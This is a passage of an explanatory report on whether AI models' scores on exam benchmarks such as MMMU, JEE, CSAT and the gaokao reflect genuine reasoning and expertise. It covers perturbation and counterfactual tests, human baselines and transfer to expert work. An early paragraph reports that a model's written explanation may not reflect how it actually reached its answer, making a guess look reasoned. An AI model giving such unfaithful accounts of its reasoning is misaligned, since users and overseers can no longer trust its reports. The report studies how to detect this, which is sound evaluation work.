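To judge the working, the panel must spot subtle errors. GPT-4o, one of the models on the panel, got only 36.5% of these questions right, though the judges also had a worked solution to compare with. Two doctoral students checked a sample, and the panel agreed with their labels 89.6% of the time, close to the 93.2% agreement between the students. The panel could still penalise a valid method that the worked solution doesn't use.

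A model's written working may not show how it got its answer. GPT-5 and many other current models work through a problem in hidden text before writing the solution that the judges read. That solution can contain a mistake that didn't affect the answer, or make a guess look reasoned. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a way to check this by editing the visual features that a model cites in its explanation and seeing whether the answer changes. If the explanation cites the 4 kilo-ohm label as a basis for the answer, but the model still answers 3.75 when the label reads 5, the explanation was false.

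Ratings of written working can also be misleading when samples are small. Mukherjee and Ghosh had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate responses to their mmJEE-Eval questions for qualities such as conceptual understanding and computation, then reviewed the ratings. Llama 4 Scout averaged 7.07 out of 10 and GPT-5 averaged 7.08, though Scout's accuracy was 40.4% and GPT-5's was 83.9%. Mukherjee and Ghosh conclude that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. They describe reviewing 400 outputs, but the published averages and standard deviations fit whole-number ratings of only seven responses from Scout and ten from GPT-5. That is far too few to show that the two models reason equally well.

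### Changes that shouldn't matter

Altering the question is a way to test a model's reasoning without having to interpret its written working. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 141,320 school-exam questions in six subjects for *MDK12-Bench* and altered a sample of them in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged.

The researchers changed the pictures by adding a plain border, inverting the colours and adding speckled noise, or redrawing the image in a slightly different style. They changed the text by replacing words with synonyms, rephrasing sentences, or changing the question format, for example from multiple-choice to fill-in-the-blank. A language model then removed questions whose meaning had changed significantly.

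The models they tested are now old, but the pattern is still useful:

| Model | Original questions (%) | Altered questions (%) | Drop (points) | Drop on easy questions | Drop on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 58.1 | 41.6 | 16.5 | 22.9 | 15.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 41.7 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7 | 31.4 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
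| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.4 | 47.0 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27.3 | 26.1 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 5.0 |

The six drops average 11.4 points, although Zhou and colleagues give the average as 13.7. *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy fell by 12.7 points when all three picture changes were combined and by 18.6 points when all three text changes were combined.

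Converting a multiple-choice question to a fill-in-the-blank one takes away the chance to guess, so these drops don't all reflect weak reasoning. If every question had four options and InternVL solved 22% of them and guessed the rest, it would score about 42%, which is what it scored on the originals. Without the options it would score 22%, with no change in its reasoning. Losing the chance to guess can't explain the whole drop, because not all the questions were multiple-choice, but it could explain much of it.

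Adding noise to the pictures also makes labels harder to read, and inverting their colours could change the correct answer to a question about litmus paper without the automatic check catching it.

Most of the models' scores fell less on hard questions than on easier ones. The longer version of the paper suggests that hard problems depend less on surface cues, but scores on those questions also started lower, so they had less room to fall.

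### Changes that should matter

If a model's answer depends on the figure, changing the figure should change the answer. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested 24 models on 687 pairs of images. Both images in a pair have the same question, but a small edit changes the correct answer. For example, a weight goes from 8 kg to 4 kg, or a mirror turns so that a laser beam ends somewhere else. The researchers generated 515 of the pairs from templates and made the other 172 by editing images from MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems.

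One reported measure is how often a model gets both images in a pair right, which is a much stricter test than getting one right. Two independent blind guesses among four options would both be right only one time in 16. A second measure, the collapse rate, is the share of pairs with at least one correct answer where the model gave the same answer to both images.

| Model | Both images right (%) | Collapse rate (%) |
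|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 80.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 |

The best models' answers depend on the image. In at most 40 of the 687 pairs, GPT-5.5 got one image right and wrongly repeated that answer for the other. It got both images right in 79% of pairs, about what a model with 89% accuracy on single images would achieve if its errors were independent. GPT-4o, from 2024, repeated its answer in about half of the pairs it got partly right.

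A low collapse rate doesn't by itself show that a model reasons soundly. Kimi K2.6 rarely repeated an answer but got both images right in only 41.6% of pairs, so it often gave different answers for the two images but got at least one wrong. A model could also change its answers at random. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues made edits of similar size to parts of the image that don't affect the answer. Qwen 3.6 Plus kept its answer 98% of the time, but GPT-5 mini did so only 60% of the time, so many of GPT-5 mini's changes had nothing to do with the relevant evidence.

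Collapse was most common when the edit was smallest, which suggests that models sometimes failed to see the change. A model that reads 8 kg where the image now says 4 kg may reason correctly from the wrong number. Zhu and colleagues accept that the test can't distinguish such misreading from memorisation or reliance on the wording. The models also had to answer before explaining, which may have lowered the scores of those that do better when they write out their working first.

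Some models did much worse when they saw the second image in the same conversation as the first. Qwen 3.6 Plus repeated its earlier answer in 39.2% of cases where the correct answer had changed, though the 6.8% in the table is based on a slightly different measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose only from 10.1% to 11.4%.

Similar pairs now exist for exam-style questions. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) describes VS-Bench, which has 800 pairs, including 200 based on MMMU-Pro. People identified the detail that decides each answer, changed it and checked that the question still made sense. VS-Bench tests whether a model looks at the image again after writing out its reasoning about a different version.

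### Finding one's own mistakes

A candidate who understands a solution can often check it. Mukherjee and Ghosh tested this by giving models their own wrong answers to JEE questions. They measured how often a model detected an error and how often it could correct the answer. They also ran the two steps in sequence, so that a model tried to correct an answer only after detecting an error.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Errors detected (%) | Errors corrected (%) | Corrected in the two-step test (%) |
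|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 10.6 | 66.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| InternVL3 78B | 22.2 | 30.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40.4 | 72.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 5.2 |

Qwen's high detection rate isn't good evidence that it can check its work. A model that called every answer wrong would detect 100% of the errors, and the published results don't include how often models rejected correct answers. GPT-5's low detection rate is also hard to compare with the others, because it made far fewer errors and those were probably harder to spot. Some may not have been errors at all, like the pendulum answer that the scoring program wrongly rejected.

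Mukherjee and Ghosh contrast these results with the large gains from letting a model try again. With three attempts, GPT-5's score rose to 100%, and Qwen's rose from 10.6% to 41.2%. This method counts a question as right if any attempt matches the key, so the model never has to decide which attempt is correct. The three-attempt scores are also all consistent with a set of only 34 questions, while the single-attempt scores cover the whole benchmark. If Qwen had a 10.6% chance on every question, three independent attempts would succeed only about 29% of the time, so the 34 questions were probably easier for it than the benchmark as a whole.

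The results suggest that the models of 2025 were poor at correcting their own answers. But this doesn't show that their right answers lacked reasoning, because a model that misreads a diagram will often misread it again when it checks its answer.

*MMErroR* (2026) gives every model the same worked solutions, each containing exactly one known error, and tests whether the model can identify the type of error.

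### Perception, knowledge or reasoning?

When a model gets a question wrong, it may have misread the figure, lacked a fact or reasoned badly. Accuracy alone doesn't show which. Suppose, as a simplification, that a correct answer requires success at all three steps and that the steps are independent. A model that reads 95% of figures correctly, knows the necessary facts 95% of the time and reasons correctly 80% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 72%. A model that reads 80% of figures correctly and succeeds at each of the other two steps 95% of the time would get the same score.

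Researchers often try to separate the causes of wrong answers by reading and labelling a sample of them, but the results depend on the labelling rule. In one JEE problem, OpenAI's o3 assumed that pieces of glass had uniform thickness, although the figure shows wedges, and then did the mathematics correctly. This could be a misreading or an unsupported assumption. Under the instructions in *Seeing with You* (2026), it would be a perception error, because any mistake that starts with misread visual information is labelled that way, even if the reasoning also fails.

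Percentages of errors can also mislead because fixing one type of error raises the share of the others. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half from perception and half from reasoning, and an improvement removes 30 of the perception errors. Reasoning errors then rise from 50% to 71% of the total although their number hasn't changed. *ThinkWise* (2026) reports a similar shift after a new training method. The share of perception errors fell by 8.4 points and the share of reasoning errors rose by 5.9, which the paper attributes to fewer perception errors, not worse reasoning.

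Some errors fit none of the three groups. *KMMMU*, a 2026 paper on a Korean counterpart of MMMU, compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B, one of which reasons at length before answering. It examined 25 mathematics questions that the reasoning version got wrong and the other got right. In 18 of them, the reasoning version had a plausible or partly correct solution but stopped before giving a final answer. Sun and colleagues found that giving questions as images of text, rather than as text, led to more calculation and formatting errors but no more conceptual or reasoning errors.

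A better method is to supply what the model might be missing and test it again. In the simplified example, writing the contents of the figure into the question would raise the first model's score from 72% to 76% and the second's from 72% to 90%. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark on explaining chemical behaviour, used this method. GPT-5.4 got 140 of 600 questions wrong. Ten of these errors were in perception, and 100 were in the last step, where the model has to decide which facts explain the behaviour. Giving models the relevant structure and chemistry fixed most perception and knowledge errors but few of the errors in the last step. This is good evidence of a weakness in reasoning, at least in this kind of chemistry.

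*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests perception and reasoning separately on the same problem. It checks whether a model can read the figure, solve the problem from a text description, and solve the original problem. Some models pass the first two tests but fail the third, which requires both abilities together, so neither "perception" nor "reasoning" correctly describes the failure.

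### What good evidence would look like

New exam questions, each written in several versions, would give good evidence of reasoning. One version would change only the appearance or wording, and another would change a value so that the answer changes. A model would get credit only if it answered every version correctly. With three versions of four options each, a model guessing independently would have a one in 64 chance of getting all three right, and a model that had memorised the original answer would fail when the value changed.

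Another version of the question would describe the figure's contents in text. If a model failed the original but solved this version, its difficulty would be in reading the figure or combining it with the question. Human experts would also read a sample of the model's working for correct answers, mainly to find shortcuts that the altered versions had not revealed. Researchers would need to test people on the same versions, because a change that looks trivial may make a question harder for everyone.

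## How models compare with human candidates and with experts

In 2026, newspapers in South Korea and China gave AI models that year's university entrance exams within weeks of candidates taking them. The exams were too recent to be in the models' training data, as older exams often are.

### This year's entrance exams

For the *Korea Times* article *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace...*, Jung (2026) tested three AI tools on the November sitting of the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), South Korea's university entrance exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions correctly, 28 in English reading and 46 in mathematics. The mathematics questions included all three electives, though each candidate takes only one.

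The free version of Perplexity got 71 questions right and one wrong. It skipped two, on a chart and a function graph, because it couldn't recover the figures from the PDF files. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, where it got two wrong and marked 12 as unconfirmed.

Jung didn't control the tools, settings or timing. Claude's time of under five minutes is its own estimate. Claude also wrote that it had checked two probability questions with Python code that listed every possible case, which no candidate can do in an exam hall. Perplexity skipped questions because it failed to read a file, so the skipped questions are weak evidence about its mathematics or English.

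Claude's perfect score is less surprising given the results of a larger test. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) gave models images of 339 CSAT mathematics questions from 2014 to 2025 and had them answer without multiple-choice options. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right at its highest reasoning setting.

China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, also has essays and long written solutions, which people have to mark. In June 2026, the Guangdong newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) gave eight models the exam and had two experienced teachers mark the open answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 shared first place in the science combination with 708 out of 750, which would put them among Guangdong's top candidates. In the history combination, only Spark X2 passed 700.

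The teachers marked the models by the same rules as human candidates. Essays scored between 53 and 57 out of 60, and the best one lost a mark for its length. Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on a hard mathematics question for using university-level notation. Some models used methods outside the syllabus, and candidates can lose marks for this even if the answer is right.

The total of 708 is only roughly comparable with a candidate's. The newspaper pieced the questions together from several versions circulating online. It had no complete Guangdong geography paper, so it used Shandong's, which affects only the history combination. Guangdong also rescales candidates' chemistry and biology marks by rank, and the newspaper doesn't mention doing the same for the models.

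### Who the people are

A human baseline is the score people get on the same questions, and it means little unless readers know who those people were and how they took the test. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues recruited college students. For *MULTI*, a set of more than 18,000 Chinese exam questions, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) recruited seven people from top Chinese universities. Mukherjee and Ghosh used the published results of people who took the real exams, as did Takami and colleagues.

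| Benchmark | People | Conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 90 college seniors, three per subject | 30 questions each, textbooks allowed | 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6% |
| MULTI | 7 people from top universities | 1,000 questions, two people per question, textbooks but no internet | 86.1% overall, 73.1% on a hard subset |
| mmJEE-Eval, 2025 exam | Candidates for the Indian Institutes of Technology | The real exam, with a time limit | 20.6% of marks to qualify, 90.1% for the top ten, 92.2% for first place |
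| Japan's national assessment, 2022 | 928,509 pupils in the last year of middle school | The real assessment | 49.7% in science, 52.0% in mathematics, 69.3% in Japanese |

Each of MMMU's three human scores combines the results of 30 students, who each answered only the 30 questions in their own subject. The three scores apparently use the lowest, middle and highest scorer in each subject. One person answering all 900 questions would probably do much worse. A model that scores 86% therefore has a breadth that few people could match, but it still falls short of the best specialists in their own fields.

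Luck may explain much of the difference between the students' scores. On 30 questions, a score near 83% has a standard error of about 7 points. If the three students in each subject were equally able and all the questions equally hard, chance would put the best student about 6 points above the average and the worst about 6 points below, close to the published gaps of 6.0 and 6.4 points. Real questions vary in difficulty, which reduces the effect of chance, but luck still raises the "best expert" score.

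The human scores for MMMU-Pro, about 73% to 85%, are only estimates. Yue, Zheng and colleagues estimated the middle level of human performance in electronics at 100%, based on nine questions.

MULTI's hard subset makes models look worse relative to people than a random selection of questions would. Zhu, Xu and colleagues chose it partly for questions that GPT-4V had answered badly, without selecting for human errors in the same way.

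The JEE candidates had a time limit, penalties for wrong answers and a university place at stake. The top-ranked candidate earned 332 of 360 marks. The best model tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, earned 300 with no time limit. Mukherjee and Ghosh place it and four other models above the 90th percentile of candidates, but the qualifying mark and top scores aren't enough to determine how many candidates scored below 300. Their results also list MMMU's student scores in the same rows as the JEE scores, so a reader could easily think India's top candidate scored 88.6% on MMMU.

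Only the Japanese figures cover a whole population, so they have no sampling error. But the Japanese assessment is meant to inform policy and teaching, so some pupils may have tried less hard than they would in an entrance exam.

Test conditions can change a human baseline as much as the choice of participants. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit. They also had people answer questions from ten such benchmarks, none of them built from exams. People scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat people under the first condition and only six under the second.

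Exam candidates get much longer than 80 milliseconds, so the gap on exam questions is probably smaller. But Kang and colleagues also found that human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when they went from offering two answer options to offering the original set. Time, answer format and access to textbooks could therefore easily determine whether a model that scores 86% on MMMU counts as better or worse than people.

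*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the models. None of the four baselines meets this standard. But a representative sample would be wrong for MMMU, whose claim concerns experts. Even the college seniors in its baseline are a doubtful choice, since most have never practised the profession they are studying for.

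### Do models find hard what people find hard?

A model and a group of pupils can get the same score by solving different questions. The Japanese data include the share of pupils who answered each question correctly, so they can show this. The table gives average scores on the open questions, marked by human raters.

| Open questions | Pupils (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
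|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (10) | 57.7 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 45.0 |
| Mathematics (10) | 53.1 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Japanese (4) | 71.2 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

All 11 models that Takami and colleagues tested did worst on the Japanese questions, which were the ones pupils did best on. The models failed to write kanji from dictation. When told to copy a sentence from the image, some made up a plausible one. Most also failed a multiple-choice question about why a pictured kanji looks unbalanced.

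Four open questions are weak evidence, and a fault in converting the paper into test items could make every model fail the same question. Still, most of the failures involve the shapes of characters or the exact text in an image, both of which pupils practise for years.

Park, Kim and Kim's Korean questions allow a much larger comparison, because the exam body publishes the share of candidates who got each one wrong. That share explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. Models therefore tend to do worse on questions that more candidates get wrong, but most of the variation has other causes, including chance.

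Some models failed questions that most candidates could solve. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 32,000 tokens on a textbook question about a geometric series and got it wrong. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 11 of the 204 easier questions correctly without reasoning but got them wrong with it.

The comparison isn't exact, because many candidates could choose from options and the models couldn't. It is also of little use for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, which leaves too few mistakes to compare their pattern with that of people's mistakes.

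Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found a weaker link on text questions from the US medical licensing exam, the SAT and a Cambridge English reading test. They treated more than 20 models as if they were a class of students and estimated how hard each question was for that class. For this they used the Rasch model, in which the probability of a right answer is

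P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance.

Questions that were hard for people were often trivial for the models. Li, Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict how hard each question would be for students. These predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty, and the difficulty calculated from the models' own answers matched it less well. The predictions were best in SAT mathematics (0.41) and worst in medicine (0.13). One possible reason is that models find long calculations hard, as people do, but have less trouble with rare medical facts because they have read far more.

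*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that even a newer model, GPT-5.4, tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing questions. Benchmark builders who use a model to sort exam questions into easy and hard will therefore probably label some questions as easy that people struggle with.

*YKSBench*, a Turkish benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 39.34%, is the best-known source of the claim that models fail questions people find easy. Its abstract gives no human score, so the claim rests on the researchers' judgement.

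GPT-5 scored much higher on another set of questions from the same exam. On *YKS Uniform* (Sert and Ertekin, 2025), which has six questions from every topic in the Turkish curriculum, it scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.7%. GPT-5's weakest subject was physics, at about 54%. That is still 15 points above its score on YKSBench, so the mix of subjects can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that YKSBench relies on figures.

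GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and stronger models may have closed much of this gap. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered the Korean chart and graph questions that Perplexity had skipped. Nobody can compare models with human candidates on YKSBench until someone publishes the candidates' results on the same questions.

### Why exams predict ability in people

An exam tests a small sample of what a candidate can do, and examiners infer the rest. This works because people learn related skills together. A student who can solve MMMU's transistor question has usually attended lectures, built circuits and worked through dozens of similar problems. An examiner can therefore reasonably expect the student to know what a transistor is for and to notice if one is overheating, although the question tests neither.

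Candidates also all have a few hours to work without a computer, and none of them can memorise every question that might come up. So the most practical way to do well is to learn general methods, which are also useful after the exam.

These links do not always hold for a model. For example, a candidate who solves a hard counting question in the CSAT shows that they can organise the cases systematically, but Claude's Python code simply lists every case, which takes much less of that skill. Claude's method is sensible and its answer is just as correct, but the mark does not indicate the same ability.

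Training can also raise a model's exam score without the wider learning a student would gain. Sert and Ertekin (2025), in *Closing the Gap*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 161.4 million tokens of textbook questions, solutions and diagrams that matched the curriculum. The trained version scored 78.6% on their Turkish questions, compared with 62.5% for the original on the leaderboard. A student who improved by 16 points through study would almost certainly also be better at explaining the subject and doing practical work. A separate test is needed to find out whether the model improved at anything besides exam questions.

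Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, make a general version of this argument. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and its scores may not have the same meaning outside it. The formal requirement is measurement invariance. If X is the set of answers, ξ the ability and g a group, then for every level y of the ability

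F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of the answers. In other words, two test-takers with the same ability should be equally likely to give any particular set of answers, whichever group they come from.

The Japanese results suggest that this doesn't hold between pupils and models. A pupil who gets 90% of the open mathematics questions right will rarely fail three of the four Japanese ones, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did that. This evidence is only suggestive, because a proper test needs many answers from each group and a statistical model of how strongly each question reflects the ability.

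Sühr and colleagues compare testing a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. The comparison fits personality tests better than mathematics tests, because it is unclear whether a model has a personality, whereas a model that solves an equation has solved it, whatever process it used. An exam score is therefore good evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but the model may not be able to do everything else that a person with that score usually can.

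Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence before they trust an inference from test scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five: the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, the pattern among the answers, the relation between scores and other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. The relation to other measures is the most useful for judging claims of expertise. Here, that means how well models do on tasks that resemble an expert's work.

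### From exams to expert work

Some of the strongest evidence that models can go beyond exams comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft AI published a study in which its system did better than physicians on simulated cases. The system and the physicians had to ask questions and order tests to get the symptoms and test results that an ordinary exam question lists.

Choosing which test to order is a large part of a doctor's skill, and exams rarely measure it. The study therefore supports the view that high exam scores reflect something useful in practice, at least in diagnosis. But a simulated case, like an exam question, has a known diagnosis. The system also didn't have to examine a frightened patient or decide what to do if the diagnosis stayed uncertain.

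Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This trial measured how much models help beginners, not what the models can do themselves. A novice may ask the wrong question, misunderstand good advice or have unsteady hands. The result applies to models from mid-2025, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. It does show that a model's good biology score doesn't guarantee that a person using it will complete the laboratory work. A hospital or company that hopes to benefit from a model with good exam results should therefore test it with the people who will use it.

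In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Nearly all exam questions are verifiable, since an examiner must be able to mark them. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, exam scores will rise faster than the ability to do open-ended work, and will become a worse guide to it as models improve.

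Verifiable and open-ended tasks overlap somewhat. The gaokao essays were open-ended, and the models scored at least 53 out of 60 on them. But an essay of about a thousand characters on a set theme, marked to a scheme, is much easier to verify than a legal strategy or a research proposal, whose quality may not be clear for years.

So far, the evidence that models have expertise is stronger for some tasks than for others, and no exam score can show where that expertise ends. Yue and colleagues similarly warn that an MMMU score does not map directly to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, the level their definition of expert AI requires.

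### What exams leave out

In MMMU's transistor question, the examiner has already decided that the voltage V<sub>CE</sub> is worth knowing, drawn the circuit and labelled every value needed to find it. An engineer with a faulty amplifier must first choose what to investigate, since the fault may be in the transistor, the power supply or a loose connection. That choice is often harder than the calculation that follows.

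The engineer also works with incomplete information. A resistor labelled 4 kilo-ohms may have drifted to 5, the diagram may be out of date, and measuring everything would take too long. The medical study is more informative than an exam score because it tested the ability to work with incomplete information. In most exams, candidates can assume that the question contains everything they need and that an answer exists.

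Designing a new amplifier can take months. A poor decision in the first week may not cause trouble until the tenth, and the engineer has to notice the problem, trace it back and decide whether to start again. Exam questions take minutes each, and a mistake on one usually doesn't affect the next. Even a model that gets 95% of independent questions right would complete a chain of 20 equally hard steps without error only about 36% of the time. It would do better if it could catch its own mistakes, but a benchmark of separate questions doesn't measure that ability.

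An expert is also responsible for the result. An engineer whose amplifier catches fire may have to explain the design to an investigator, compensate a customer or give up a licence, whereas a candidate who gets a transistor question wrong loses a few marks. Users can't tell from a model's score who should bear the consequences when its advice is wrong, so they have to agree on that before they rely on it.
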